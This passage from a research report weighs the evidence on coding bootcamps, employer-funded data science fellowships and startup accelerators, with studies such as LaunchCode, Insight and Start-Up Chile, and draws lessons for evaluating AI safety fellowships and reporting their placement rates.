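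The Medellín trial also found no significant effect on getting a skilled or technical job, but that estimate should be treated with caution. The report gives the same numbers for skilled jobs as for starting a business, down to the last decimal place, which suggests a copying error in one of the two tables. The report's summary still suggests that bootcamps may help people get high-quality jobs. This is based partly on interviews and group discussions with students in Beirut and Nairobi, where there was no control group, and the Medellín results don't support it statistically.

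The trial was also too small to be conclusive. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect only an effect on employment of at least 13 percentage points. A bootcamp that moved one student in ten from unemployment into work would be a success by most standards, but this trial would probably have missed that effect. Many participants were also students who went back to university when the course ended, so six months may have been too soon to measure its effect on employment.

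The course had problems that a better-run bootcamp might avoid. Thieves robbed several students at the training centres in the first weeks, until the city arranged police escorts to the nearest station. World Tech Makers never delivered the planned training in social and emotional skills. The result is weak evidence against bootcamps in general, but it shows that a reported placement rate of 60% to 100% is a poor guide to what to expect from a new programme elsewhere.

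A larger trial, by Aramburu and colleagues (2021), had a better result. According to Jabbari and colleagues, it randomised 802 women in Colombia and Argentina and found that a bootcamp significantly increased their employment in technology jobs. The two trials differ in size, students and outcome, so both results may be correct.

### LaunchCode after four years

The longest follow-up of a bootcamp covers LaunchCode's main course, 20 weeks of evening classes followed by a paid apprenticeship of 12 to 52 weeks with a local employer. Jabbari and colleagues used income and employment records from a credit bureau to study 2,141 applicants, including people LaunchCode had rejected. These were only 15% of the 14,022 people in LaunchCode's files, partly because the researchers dropped anyone without complete records for the four years after the course began.

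LaunchCode uses a problem-solving test to decide whom to admit. The researchers treated the score as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that affects later earnings only by changing a person's chance of admission. They predicted each applicant's chance of admission from the score, age, education, earlier income and other recorded characteristics, then checked whether applicants with a higher predicted chance had better outcomes.

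Six months after the course began, admission had lowered annual income by an estimated $4,365, perhaps because people were studying or doing low-paid apprenticeships. After four years, it had raised annual income by an estimated $8,831. Both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. Admission did not increase employment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at any point. The three-year estimate was a decrease of 7.8 percentage points, also significant only at the 10% level.

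A large rise in income with no rise in STEM employment is a strange result for a programming course. One explanation is how the researchers identified STEM jobs. The records showed each person's employer but not their occupation, so anyone at a firm in "professional, scientific and technical services" counted as having a STEM job. That leaves out a programmer at a bank and includes a receptionist at an engineering firm.

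People who are good at solving programming problems, which the test measures, may also earn more even when LaunchCode rejects them. The estimated income gain from LaunchCode would then include that difference. Jabbari and colleagues argue that most applicants have only moderate scores, too low to get them a STEM job without the course. But the test also measures critical thinking, which is useful in many jobs. A regression discontinuity would rest on a weaker assumption, and the researchers suggest it for future work with larger samples.

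They also made a matched comparison between rejected applicants and people who got different distances through the programme.

| Compared with similar rejected applicants, after four years | Annual income | STEM employment |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the course only | +$3,375 | +2.9 points |
| Completed the course and an apprenticeship | +$6,710 | +3.2 points |

The difference between the two rows mixes the effect of the apprenticeship with the employers' selection, so it doesn't show that the apprenticeship doubled the gain. Employers chose the apprentices and presumably noticed qualities that don't appear in the data. Some students waited months for a placement or never got one.

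The average also combines very different results for women and men. Women (a group in which the researchers included non-binary people) who completed the apprenticeship earned about $14,200 a year more than rejected women after four years, while men who completed it earned about the same as rejected men. This may be because men with some programming ability could already get into the industry without LaunchCode, while women gained more from its introductions to employers. The data can't confirm this, and it would be unwise to build a programme around one subgroup result.

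The share of rejected applicants working in STEM rose from 4% a year before the course to 13% six months after it began, even though they had not taken it. If they had been admitted, readers of a before-and-after survey would have attributed that nine-point rise to LaunchCode.

An earlier study by Jabbari and other colleagues surveyed roughly 1,000 applicants and found that admission increased both income and STEM employment. The later study, which used the credit bureau's records, found no increase in STEM employment. The difference may be due to the change of data or to the cruder definition of a STEM job.

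A course's format seems to affect whether people finish it. Chun and colleagues found that students on LaunchCode's full-time course were about five times as likely to complete it as similar students on the evening course, and about twelve times as likely to complete an apprenticeship. But people who can study full-time for months differ from those who can't, and matching may not capture those differences. Safety fellowships that pay a stipend for full-time work remove some of the obstacles to studying full-time, so they may have fewer dropouts regardless of how good their mentorship is.

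### Job training linked to a particular industry

Better evidence for short courses comes from sector-based training, which works closely with employers in one industry to prepare people for specific occupations there. These programmes mostly serve people on low wages. Jabbari and colleagues cite two randomised trials. Maguire and colleagues (2010) followed 1,014 people in three programmes and found gains in employment and earnings. Schaberg (2017) followed 2,564 people at four providers and found higher earnings after three years.

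In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg (2022) reviewed the randomised trials and found earnings gains of 12% to 34% after training. Most of the gain came from better-paid jobs in better-paid industries, and less from moving unemployed people into work. A placement rate that counts any job would miss much of this gain, because someone who moves from a shop to an IT support desk has a job both before and after.

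The programmes in the review all screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, taught skills that led to a certificate employers recognised, helped people with practical problems, and had close links to firms that were hiring. Katz and colleagues think the combination matters. An individual firm has little reason to pay for a certificate that a worker can take to a competitor, so somebody else has to provide the training. Even with the certificate, a person with an unusual background may never get an interview unless the programme can vouch for them. And the programme needs to screen applicants because employers will stop listening to it if it sends them unsuitable people.

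The lotteries took place among applicants who had already passed screening, so selection at that stage does not explain the gains of 12% to 34%. But these gains are little evidence of what the same course would do for applicants who failed screening.

Safety fellowships combine the same elements: careful selection, research training, and mentors who often work at the organisations that hire. The sectoral trials make it more plausible that this combination has a real effect, but the size of the effect for fellowships is much harder to estimate from them. Many people in the trials had low-paid jobs and few contacts in the industry they wanted to enter, whereas a typical applicant to a selective fellowship already has a strong degree and other options. Employers also screen candidates themselves, and some have paid data science fellowships to screen candidates for them.

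### A weaker market for beginners

Nearly all this evidence comes from a time when employers wanted more junior programmers than they do now. In December 2024 the education company 2U, which ran bootcamps for many universities, announced that it would stop offering them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that by July 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen almost 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older developers held up much better. The paper attributes part of the fall to AI that can do the simpler programming tasks. Higher interest rates and a correction after the 2021 hiring boom are also likely causes.

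A bootcamp could therefore teach as well as it did in 2019 and place far fewer people. Conversely, if safety organisations double the number of junior researchers they hire, most fellowships' placement rates will rise even if none of the fellowships has improved. Comparing participants with people who didn't get in would help separate the effect of the market from that of the programme, because both groups face the same market. A placement rate alone can't do this, and an average over all past cohorts can hide a bad recent year if earlier years were good.

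### Rules for reporting a placement rate

A fellowship can avoid most of these problems without running a trial. Before a cohort starts, it should write down what will count as a placement and when it will check, for example six, eighteen and thirty-six months after the fellowship ends. The placement rate's denominator should include everyone who started, with separate categories for people who drop out, stop answering or start a PhD.

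Placement categories need some thought because careers in AI safety are irregular. A permanent research job, a six-month contract, a personal grant and a place in another fellowship are all useful, but a donor will value them differently. Jobs at the fellowship itself should be reported separately, as they were under the CIRR standard. So should people who were already working in AI safety when they applied, because a fellowship could otherwise reach a high placement rate by admitting them.

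When some students' outcomes are unknown, the job placement rate should be reported as a range. In the invented bootcamp, 30 of the 100 students had full-time programming jobs, 40 definitely did not, and the school knew nothing about 20 dropouts and 10 graduates. Its true rate on the strictest definition was therefore between 30% and 60%. Public profiles and a few phone calls would narrow that range with little effort, and would help more than sending more questions to the people who always reply.

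The headline figure should always appear with its definition, the number of people and the date, including in recruitment posts and fundraising appeals. For example, a fellowship could write "In June 2027, 41 of the 60 people who started in summer 2026 had paid full-time work in AI safety; 9 could not be reached" instead of "80% of our alumni work in AI safety". This takes one more line but would let applicants compare fellowships, which the current figures rarely allow.

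Bootcamps had little reason to follow such rules, because each school feared losing students to competitors with looser ones. Safety fellowships also compete for applicants, but a few large donors pay for most of them. Those donors could require the same breakdown from every fellowship they fund, so that none would look worse than its rivals for reporting honestly.

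## What did employer-funded fellowships do for PhDs entering data science?

In the 2010s several fellowships offered people with PhDs a free way into data science, the work of analysing a company's data and building predictive models from it. Employers covered the cost, usually by paying a fee for each fellow they hired. This gave the organisers a strong reason to place fellows in jobs, but much less reason to care whether they would have found jobs anyway.

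### Insight, from eight fellows to closure

Jake Klamka, a physicist from the University of Toronto, started Insight Data Science in 2012 after his own slow move from research into technology. In *Transitioning from Academia to Data Science* (2019), a podcast by Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed him, he recalls asking companies why they weren't hiring his academic friends. Managers told him his friends were brilliant but needed another month or two of mentoring, which nobody had time to give. Klamka offered to provide it. He says pretty much all of the eight fellows in his first session got jobs, at companies including Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and Square.

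Insight settled on a seven-week, full-time program. Fellows chose a project in the first week, built it over the next few, and spent the last three presenting it to companies and preparing for interviews. By February 2019, Insight ran three sessions a year across five cities, with just over 300 fellows per session, and had more than 2,000 alumni. Insight's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from around summer 2020, reports over 15,000 applications a year, which implies an admission rate of about 6%. People could apply repeatedly, so the share of applicants who eventually got in was probably somewhat higher.

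The same page claims that 88% of fellows accepted a job in their chosen field within six months, at an average starting salary of about $127,000. Earlier claims were stronger. *Yet Another PhD to Data Science Post (Part II)* (2015), written by a fellow, cites a 100% placement rate from Insight's website. But *Data in Search of Scientists*, Goldberg's article for the University of Toronto's magazine, reports only that the "vast majority" of fellows who looked for data-related jobs found one within four months. Since that claim counts only job seekers, the fall from 100% to 88% may reflect a stricter definition.

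Insight also claimed that its fellows earned 24% more than others in the industry, based on figures from the jobs site Glassdoor. But 98% of the fellows in its two data science programmes had, or were about to get, a PhD or medical degree, so they would probably have earned some of that premium without Insight.

In October 2019, USC Viterbi's *Upcoming deadlines for Insight Programs* (2019) described the fellowships as tuition-free and "fully funded by top companies". By summer 2020, Insight was charging fellows who found a relevant job paying at least $90,000 within six months. They owed either $24,000 or 12% of their gross income for two years, about $30,500 on a salary of $127,000. Insight had also suspended its security and product management programmes and its Toronto site, citing the pandemic. It was still recruiting in October 2020, when Childress (2020), in *Request to Share*, asked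 a contact at MIT to tell graduating students about the winter session. Course Report's *Insight Data Science* now lists the school as closed.

### The Data Incubator and Faculty

Michael Li, a former data scientist at Foursquare, launched The Data Incubator in New York in 2014. VentureBeat's *NY gets new bootcamp for data scientists* reported more than 1,000 applications for the first session, and Li said he would have to accept a smaller share than Harvard's 5.8%. Later sessions lasted eight weeks and took 50 people from about 2,000 applications, according to Society for Science's *Alumni to watch*. The programme was still free in summer 2020, according to UMBC's *Summer Data Science Fellowship Opportunity*, but Pathrise, a competitor, later listed The Data Incubator's price as $10,000.

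In Britain, two former PhD students, Marc Warner and Angie Ma, and a lecturer, Daniel Hulme, founded The ASI, which later became the AI consultancy Faculty. Fifty people had completed its free fellowship after three rounds, according to the London Centre for Nanotechnology's *LCN Scientists launch Data Science Fellowship*. Fellows now get two weeks of training, then a paid six-to-eight-week placement on a project for a host company.

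| | Insight | The Data Incubator | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 weeks | 6 weeks, later 8 | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Applications per place | About 17 | About 40 | About 18, if rounds stayed the same size |
| Cost to fellows at first | Free | Free | Free |
| Cost to fellows later | $24,000 or 12% of income for two years | Up to $10,000 | Free, with a paid placement |

Faculty's *Kick-start your data science career in just 9 weeks* states that host companies hire more than 95% of fellows. Faculty also claims that 98% of fellows move into AI roles. It gives no year or number of people for either figure. Faculty says in an advertisement on the jobs site Simplify for a new Australian fellowship that "a high percentage" of fellows join its own staff, so some of the successful placements are at Faculty itself.

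Faculty's fellowship may have lasted because host companies get a finished project whether or not they hire anyone, and because Faculty's consulting business can use the recruits and contacts. Not every British programme was free to participants. Science to Data Science (S2DS), in which small groups spend five weeks on a company's problem, charged £800 for its virtual version, according to a 2020 alumnus on the review site SwitchUp.

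### What a fee for each hire rewards

Under The Data Incubator's original arrangement, Li chose the fellows and trained them for free. About 20 companies agreed to meet them, with no obligation to hire. A company that hired a fellow paid roughly what it would have paid a recruiter, so The Data Incubator presumably earned nothing from fellows who found no job or went back to a university.

Suppose training a fellow costs a programme $10,000, and companies pay it $25,000 for each fellow they hire. The programme is choosing between two applicants, one nearly ready for a job and the other unlikely to be hired.

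| Applicant | Chance of a job without the programme | Chance with it | Gain | Programme's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly ready | 80% | 90% | 10 points | $12,500 |
| Long shot | 10% | 50% | 40 points | $2,500 |

The long shot gains four times as much from the programme, but the programme earns five times as much from the other applicant, because its income depends on each applicant's chance of getting a job after the programme, not on how much the programme raises that chance. If a weak market cuts both applicants' chances after the programme by a third, the programme still makes $5,000 on the stronger applicant but loses about $1,700 on the long shot. It would then do best to admit fewer people and choose them more cautiously.

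The real programmes chose their fellows much as we would expect from this arithmetic. Li told VentureBeat that his fellows would arrive with 90% of the hard-to-learn skills, and Ma made almost the same claim about scientists in general. When Klamka asked the heads of data science teams what would make them want to hire someone, they named side projects and curiosity, so he looked for applicants who had both. One early fellow, a Berkeley mathematician who went on to work at Facebook, already had the qualities employers wanted when she joined Insight, since she had been analysing data for fun.

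*My Experience with Insight Fellowship* is by a political science PhD who began coding in Python around February 2019. The writer applied to Insight three times that year and had five interviews, but was not accepted, and admits to having been unready for hard technical questions. A programme that aimed to change people's careers as much as possible might have been more interested in this applicant.

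However, employers have no reason to keep paying for people they would have found on their own. A fee therefore also pushes a programme towards good candidates whom employers overlook, and in 2012 physicists and neuroscientists may well have been among them. In Insight's *Data Science Fellows Program*, Carlos Faham, who became an engineering manager at LinkedIn, recalls that every company he applied to before the fellowship turned him down, and that some of them later pursued him with offers. Insight chose that testimonial for its advertising, but selection alone can't easily explain the change in employers' responses, unless the job market or his own preparation changed a lot in the meantime.

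The fee also makes a programme's size depend on hiring. An alumnus on SwitchUp said that several companies that used to hire many Insight fellows had stopped recruiting through Insight. Even without a recession, a large employer may stop needing an intermediary once it has hired enough fellows to know where to find more.

### Skills, introductions and screening

Insight offered little formal teaching and promised "No classes, no textbooks". Fellows learned by building something and hearing quickly from mentors and alumni what was wrong with it. Klamka thought many academics knew plenty of algorithms but had trouble explaining what a company should do with the results. For example, he much preferred one fellow's tool for checking whether solar panels would pay off on a homeowner's roof to a general analysis of solar power in California.

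A few weeks of such practice could plausibly make a researcher much more employable. But Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, told VentureBeat that bright people could pick up the missing material quickly. If he was right, some of them could have learned it on their own.

Introductions to employers may have mattered more. In SimpleLeadership's *What is it like to be an Insight Data Science Fellow?*, a manager who had hired several fellows says that Insight invited companies to meet each cohort early on, before anyone applied for a job. The alumnus on SwitchUp said the network and access were "by far" the biggest value, and were worth having even for someone who could get a data science job without Insight. The fellow who had seen the 100% placement rate warned that no bootcamp could make a company hire anyone, but called the programme an "excessively large" foot in the door.

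Fellowships screened candidates for employers. A job advertisement for a data scientist could attract hundreds of applications, and Mashable's chief technology officer complained to VentureBeat that a résumé and an interview gave only a shallow idea of what a person could build. A fellowship had already rejected most of its own applicants, and each remaining candidate had a recent project to show. Faculty's *Hire Europe's top AI talent* offers companies "pre-screened" graduates, a shorter time to hire and the chance to "hire risk-free".

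This service can be worth a lot to employers even if it changes no fellow's career. Suppose each interview takes $1,000 of staff time, and a company would hire one in 20 of the people it interviews from an ordinary job advertisement but one in two of the fellows it interviews. It would spend an average of $20,000 on interviews for each hire from the advertisement and $2,000 for each fellow it hires. Any fee below $18,000 per hire would therefore save the company money, even if the fellow would otherwise have taken an identical job elsewhere the next week.

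Companies paid for these fellowships, so they must have valued something about them, but that doesn't show that the fellows learned much. It also doesn't show that more people became data scientists, since a fellow may have taken a job that another candidate would otherwise have got.

### What the career data can show

There is no well-known controlled evaluation of Insight, The Data Incubator or Faculty's fellowship, and the success rates they advertise have no comparison group. The evidence for a large effect is therefore mostly testimony like Faham's and employers' willingness to pay.

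*5 Pros and 5 Cons of Insight Data Science Fellowship* (2019), written by a fellow who was glad to have done the programme, points out that readers could "just get a job" and start earning sooner. Training took seven weeks and the median wait for a job afterwards was eight, so someone who already had an offer at Insight's average salary would give up 15 weeks' pay, or about $37,000. Someone who would otherwise have searched for a year could earn more by doing the fellowship.

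National surveys of PhD graduates can show how many physicists or neuroscientists move into industry and what they earn there, which gives a rough baseline for a figure like 88%. But the surveys include people who wanted a postdoctoral post, while applicants to Insight had already decided to leave academic research. A rise in moves to industry during the 2010s can't be attributed to the fellowships either, because companies' demand for data scientists was growing at the same time. Even a large effect on Insight's fellows would barely show up in national figures, since Insight took around 900 people a year at its largest, some of them engineers without PhDs, while American universities award tens of thousands of science doctorates a year.

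A better comparison would have needed the names of rejected applicants, which only Insight could have provided. For *Insight Data Science Fellows*, a rejected applicant curious about who got in collected the details of 794 fellows from Insight's website, including their employers and job titles.

### When donors pay instead of employers

Philanthropy pays for most AI safety fellowships, and many mentors work at organisations that later hire fellows. Like Faculty's host companies during a placement, a mentor who supervises someone for twelve weeks learns much more about them than an interviewer could. The mentor's organisation gets this work trial without paying a recruiter's fee. That seems a reasonable subsidy for a small non-profit, but when a rich AI company hires the fellow, donors may be covering recruitment costs that the company would willingly have paid. Anthropic runs its own fellowship,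 so at least one such company seems to find the trial worth paying for.

A donor-funded safety fellowship can admit the long shot from the example above, or help someone into a university or government job that earns it no fee. But if donors judge the fellowship by its placement rate, it still does better by admitting the applicant who is nearly ready.

A data science programme funded by philanthropy ran into similar limits. Data Science for Social Good was a summer fellowship whose projects served governments and non-profits, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt's family foundation paid for its first four years. Data Science for Social Good (2017) announced that the programme had cancelled its 2017 session after that funding ended. Every year, the programme also turned away smart and passionate applicants with minimal technical skills, a decision it called painful. It did not do this to earn hiring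 fees. A summer may be too short to teach someone to program and also finish a useful project.

Relying on one donor can thus be as risky as relying on a hiring boom. One advantage of fees over grants is that a programme finds out quickly when employers stop valuing its graduates. A safety fellowship with a multi-year grant could spend years supplying people whom its mentors' organisations would have hired anyway. Its donors could ask the richest of those organisations to pay for each fellow they hire. A refusal would suggest that they value the fellowship's screening and training less than its placement rate implies.

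## Do startup accelerators improve the startups they admit?

A startup accelerator is a short, selective programme that helps new companies improve their plans and find investors. Susan Cohen and Yael Hochberg's definition, given in *What Startup Accelerators Really Do*, has four features: a fixed term, a cohort that starts and finishes together, mentoring, and a final "demo day" when founders present their companies to investors. Most accelerators last three months and provide a little money. Hallen, Cohen and Bingham report in *Do Accelerators Work?* (2019) that a typical American accelerator in 2011 and 2012 paid $15,000 to $20,000 for 6% to 8% of a startup's shares. The best studies suggest that some accelerators help their startups and that advice may matter more than cash, but the estimates are much less precise than they first appear.

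The accelerator format draws partly on academic research. Y Combinator, which backed Insight's founder, ran the first accelerator in the summer of 2005 with eight startups. Its co-founder Paul Graham had a PhD in computer science, and Y Combinator gave the startups about as much as a graduate student's summer stipend. Techstars followed in 2007 and added intensive mentoring by local entrepreneurs and investors. Accelerators differ from safety fellowships mainly in that they admit teams that already have a company, while a fellow often joins a project that a mentor has proposed.

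### Why famous alumni prove little

Dropbox and Airbnb both went through accelerators. Hallen and colleagues cite estimates that about 7,000 startups had done so by the time of their study and had raised over $30 billion in total, an average of more than $4 million. But a few companies raise most of the money, so the average doesn't show what a typical startup raised. If 99 startups raise $500,000 each and one raises $500 million, the average is about $5.5 million.

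Another popular figure is that a third of the American companies that in 2015 raised a "Series A" (usually their first large round of venture capital) had been through an accelerator. Selection alone could explain that share, because leading programmes received 1,000 to 2,000 applications per cohort and interviewed the most promising founders.

Another problem with survival rates is that survival isn't always good. Founders can keep a hopeless company going for years by living cheaply and refusing to give up.

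### Start-Up Chile's two cutoffs

Start-Up Chile is a government programme that brings founders from around the world to Santiago for six months. It gives each startup about $40,000 and shared office space, and takes no shares in return. From the fourth cohort, a minority of participants also got a place in the programme's entrepreneurship school. Admission to the programme and to the school each depended on a score, so *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) uses a regression discontinuity to estimate the effect of each.

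Three to five judges, randomly assigned from a network of about 200 experts, scored each application to the programme itself on the team, the project and its likely benefit to entrepreneurship in Chile. The company running the application process ranked the startups by average score, and a government agency normally selected the top 100. The agency sometimes chose a younger company ranked lower, and some founders declined their offers, so ranking just above the cutoff raised a startup's chance of taking part by only 16 to 32 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The data cover 3,258 applicants to seven cohorts, of whom 616 took part.

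Two months into the programme, participants could compete for a place in the school by giving a five-minute pitch, which judges scored out of 5. Of the 276 startups that pitched, 59 won places. There was no official pass mark, but staff told the researchers that they generally rejected anyone below 3.6. In the records, 8% of startups scoring 3.1 to 3.5 got in, compared with 54% of those scoring 3.6 to 4.0.

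The school involved less teaching than its name suggests. Founders had half-hour monthly meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts, where they set goals and had to account for their progress. They also represented Start-Up Chile at public events, met visitors such as Steve Wozniak, and appeared on its website. Startups that didn't get into the school kept their cash and office space, so the comparison at the second cutoff measures what the school added to those benefits.

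Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee searched online records for every applicant's progress up to four years after it entered, or would have entered, the accelerator. The table gives their simplest estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Raw gap between participants and other applicants | Effect of cash and office space, at the cutoff | Effect of adding the school, at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
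| Raised capital | +6.2 points | −0.5 points (8.9) | +21.0 points (11.8) |
| Number of employees | +0.7 | −1.7 (1.3) | +2.0 (1.1) |
| Survival | +30.5 points | −3.7 points (23.3) | +8.7 points (18.3) |

"Survival" here means having a profile in CB Insights, a database of young companies, so it is closer to a measure of prominence. An organiser could truthfully have advertised that participants were 30 percentage points more likely than other applicants to survive on this measure. Among applicants near the cutoff, however, the researchers found no detectable effect of cash and office space on this or any other outcome. Much of the 30-point gap could therefore come from selection.

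### How precise are the Chilean estimates?

The study's failure to detect an effect of cash is only weak evidence that cash has no effect. The plausible effect on a startup's chance of raising capital ranges from a fall of about 18 percentage points to a rise of about 17. Only 2.6% of all applicants raised capital according to the online records, so a rise of five points would have roughly tripled the typical startup's chances, yet this study would almost certainly have missed it. The estimate is imprecise partly because the cutoff changed so few startups' participation, and dividing by that small difference in participation magnifies the noise.

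Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee reply that the estimates change sign from one model to another and that their sample was usually large enough. But they judged the sample size by calculating how many startups they would need to detect effects as large as their own estimates. One of those estimates is a loss of 2.9 employees per startup, when the average non-participant had only 0.4. A sample large enough to detect such an implausibly large effect may still be too small to detect a realistic one.

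The school's effect is uncertain too. The 21-point increase in the chance of raising capital, estimated from online data, has a plausible range of −2 to +44 points and is significant only at the 10% level. In one version of the analysis, removing a single startup made it insignificant even at that level. A survey of participants gave a larger estimate of 46 points, significant at the 5% level, but it covered only 145 of the 276 startups that had pitched. Among startups that scored within a point of the cutoff, the online estimate rose to 31 points, while the survey estimate fell to 22 and was no longer significant.

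The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee write that the school tripled the average amount of capital raised, from about $37,000 to $112,000. They base this on a coefficient of 3.03 on the logarithm of dollars raised, which would ordinarily mean an increase of about twentyfold. Most startups in the online data had raised nothing, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers entered zero in place of the logarithm. With so many substituted values, neither the threefold nor the twentyfold figure is reliable.

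The estimated effects on raising capital of schooling and of cash with a desk differ by 21.5 points. The standard error of that difference is about 15 if the two errors are independent, so chance could explain it. The estimates also apply to different startups. The one for cash and a desk applies to companies near the bottom of the admitted group, and the one for schooling applies to participants who gave a middling pitch. The study gives some reason to think that regular meetings and introductions added something to cash and a desk, but much less reason to think that the cash was wasted.

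### Accountability or a badge?

The school might have helped through any combination of practical knowledge, contacts, greater confidence, certification and accountability, and Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee can't separate these effects. They argue that accountability could help because overconfident founders don't see why they need someone to check on their progress, so they wouldn't arrange it themselves. A monthly meeting imposes these checks at little cost.

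Certification is at least as plausible an explanation, because Start-Up Chile treated the school's members as its best companies and publicised them. Any funding this publicity attracted would still be an effect of the school, but another programme couldn't reproduce it by copying the meetings.

The article discloses that Leatherbee sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research and that the government agency that funds the programme helped pay for the study. These ties don't make the results wrong, but the case for more schooling over more cash would be stronger if independent researchers had found the same thing elsewhere.

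### Startups that almost got in

Hallen and colleagues obtained confidential lists from three well-regarded American accelerators, covering four cohorts in 2011 and 2012. They compared 45 startups that were admitted with 217 that were rejected after reaching the second-to-last round of selection. Together these were about the top 7% of more than 3,100 applicants. The accelerators hadn't ranked the finalists, so the researchers couldn't compare startups just above and just below a cutoff. They adjusted for the founders' education, work history and earlier fundraising, among other things, and gave more weight to startups that resembled those in the other group.

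The accelerators shared their lists on condition of anonymity, so the cohorts have letters instead of names. Cohorts E-2011 and E-2012 come from the same accelerator. The table shows the estimated effects up to summer 2014.

| Cohort | Still operating or acquired | Money raised | Web traffic after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-2012 | +26 points | +171% | +917% |
| E-2012 | +32 points | +47% | +705% |
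| X-2012 | +35 points | +47% | +88% |
| E-2011 | +21 points | No significant effect | −33% |

At face value, three of the four cohorts benefited a great deal. The estimates for E are surprising, since the same accelerator apparently reduced web traffic one year and multiplied it by eight the next. Its directors thought the programme had improved. Chance is another good explanation, because each cohort had only 10 to 12 startups in the analysis, and a single popular website could change the average.

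The published margins of error don't properly reflect this. The standard error for cohort B's effect on survival is 2.8 percentage points, but with 12 startups, one closure changes the survival rate by more than eight points. The researchers calculated their standard errors by treating each cohort and each pool of rejected finalists as one unit, which leaves only eight units, too few for the method to work well. The true uncertainty must be several times larger.

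The two groups may also not have been alike. One director described a seven-and-a-half-hour meeting to choose the final companies. Hallen and colleagues take this as a sign that the finalists were almost indistinguishable, but the directors could equally have spent those hours discussing qualities that don't appear in anyone's data. Some differences were visible. For example, having a founder who had previously raised venture capital increased a finalist's chance of getting in from about 14% to 69%. The researchers adjusted for that, but they acknowledge that other differences in quality may remain.

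They also tried to test whether the accelerators helped mainly by certifying startups to investors. If so, admission should help less when a founder has already started a company, because investors have other evidence about that founder. But admission increased fundraising more for teams with such a founder. This is only weak evidence that accelerators help through what founders learn, because experienced founders may also make better use of an introduction to an investor.

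In *Identifying and boosting "gazelles"*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Reyes used differences between judges to study an accelerator in Colombia. Some judges give higher marks than others, so two equally good startups can have different chances of admission depending on who reads their applications. If judges are assigned without regard to the startups' quality, comparing startups that drew generous judges with startups that drew strict ones works much like a lottery. The researchers concluded that accelerators can both identify gazelles, which are young companies that grow very fast, and help them grow. The method needs no fixed cutoff, but it again measures a local effect, limited to startups whose admission depended on the judge.

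### Closing sooner

An accelerator might also help by persuading founders to close their companies. Sandy Yu found in *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* that accelerator companies closed earlier and more often than other companies, and had raised less money when they closed. A separate comparison with rejected applicants supported these findings. She suggests that accelerators help founders learn sooner whether a company is any good.

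Suppose ten startups enter an accelerator and eight of them will fail whatever anybody does. Without the accelerator, the founders of those eight would give up after 30 months, but mentors convince them to stop after 12. At 18 months, 20% of the accelerator's startups survive, compared with 100% of an identical group that didn't attend one. The programme gave eight teams another year and a half to do something better, but a donor who looked only at survival would conclude that it was a disaster.

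Early closure is not always a benefit, though. More startups might also close because accelerators admit weaker companies or give founders bad advice. The comparison with rejected applicants makes it less likely that accelerators admit weaker companies. It doesn't rule out bad advice, because a promising company that closes too early looks the same in the data as a hopeless one that closes in time.

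In Sabrina Howell's research on startup competitions, low-ranked founders who learned their rank were more likely to abandon their ventures than similar founders who weren't told theirs, which supports the idea that founders respond to bad news. Whether they were right to quit depends on how good the judges were. In Start-Up Chile, scores from a five-minute pitch barely predicted how startups would later perform, once researchers accounted for which side of the cutoff a startup was on, so founders shouldn't give up because of a score like that.

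These findings seem to conflict with those of Hallen and colleagues, who found that accelerated startups were 21 to 35 percentage points more likely to be operating or to have been acquired. The Chilean study found no clear effect on survival. Accelerators may well save some startups and lead others to close, with the balance depending on whom they admit and when researchers measure survival. If so, the average effect could be near zero even when the effects on individual startups are large.

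### Who gives the advice, and how fast

For the other half of their study, Hallen and colleagues interviewed founders, mentors and directors at eight early American accelerators. They found that five of the eight gave founders an unusual amount of advice in a very short time. Founders at one accelerator met up to 75 mentors with different backgrounds, as well as potential customers, and a founder at another described "six meetings a day, six days a week, for six weeks".

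Such a schedule left little time to build anything, partly by design. One director wanted to slow founders down so that they didn't spend months pursuing dead ends. At accelerator E, founders spent the first month meeting mentors and interviewing customers, the second developing the product, and the third preparing for the demo day. In regular meetings with the director, founders had to decide how to act on the conflicting advice they had received.

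Many founders already knew how to write software but not what was worth building. At accelerator B, the two founders of one company disagreed about whether to sell to universities or corporations. Investors and entrepreneurs repeatedly told them that they couldn't raise money in higher education, so the company switched to corporations and one of the founders left. They might have learned the same thing much more slowly by trying to sell to universities for a year. But the advice was about what investors would fund, not what universities needed.

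Many of the accelerators also had teams report to each other every week or even every day, and founders got most of their technical help from others in their cohort. Sharing information this way is easier when the companies aren't direct competitors.

None of this shows that concentrated advice works better than advice spread over a longer period. The researchers chose eight well-regarded programmes for their interviews, and these differed in many other ways. Start-Up Chile's school also seems to have helped, though it was far less intense, with half-hour monthly meetings. A convincing test would concentrate advice in the first month for some startups and spread it evenly for others in the same programme.

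### From startups to research projects

Structured accountability is easy to copy. A fellowship could have fellows write down a monthly goal and later explain to someone other than their mentor whether they met it. Fellows who see an attentive mentor every week would probably gain little from this, but those with a famous and busy mentor might gain a lot. The Chilean results are mildly discouraging for programmes that offer only a grant and a desk. However, some people could not afford to join a safety fellowship without a stipend, so the results don't show that a fellowship could cut its stipend without losing anything.

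Stopping weak projects early should be valuable in research too. A fellow who discovers in the third week of a twelve-week fellowship that an experiment can't answer the question has nine weeks left for a better experiment. But if the fellowship expects a paper from everybody, the fellow has a reason to continue with the first one. The fellowship could instead count a well-explained decision to stop as a good result, and publish how many projects ended that way and when.

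The risk is that mentors will stop the wrong projects. A research idea can look unpromising for years before it works, whereas a startup can find out within weeks whether customers will pay. Hallen and colleagues question how useful so much consultation would be when the main uncertainty is technical, as in drug development. Mentors from the same small field may also share blind spots, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. It would be safer for mentors to end a project because a specific test failed than because they found the idea unexciting.

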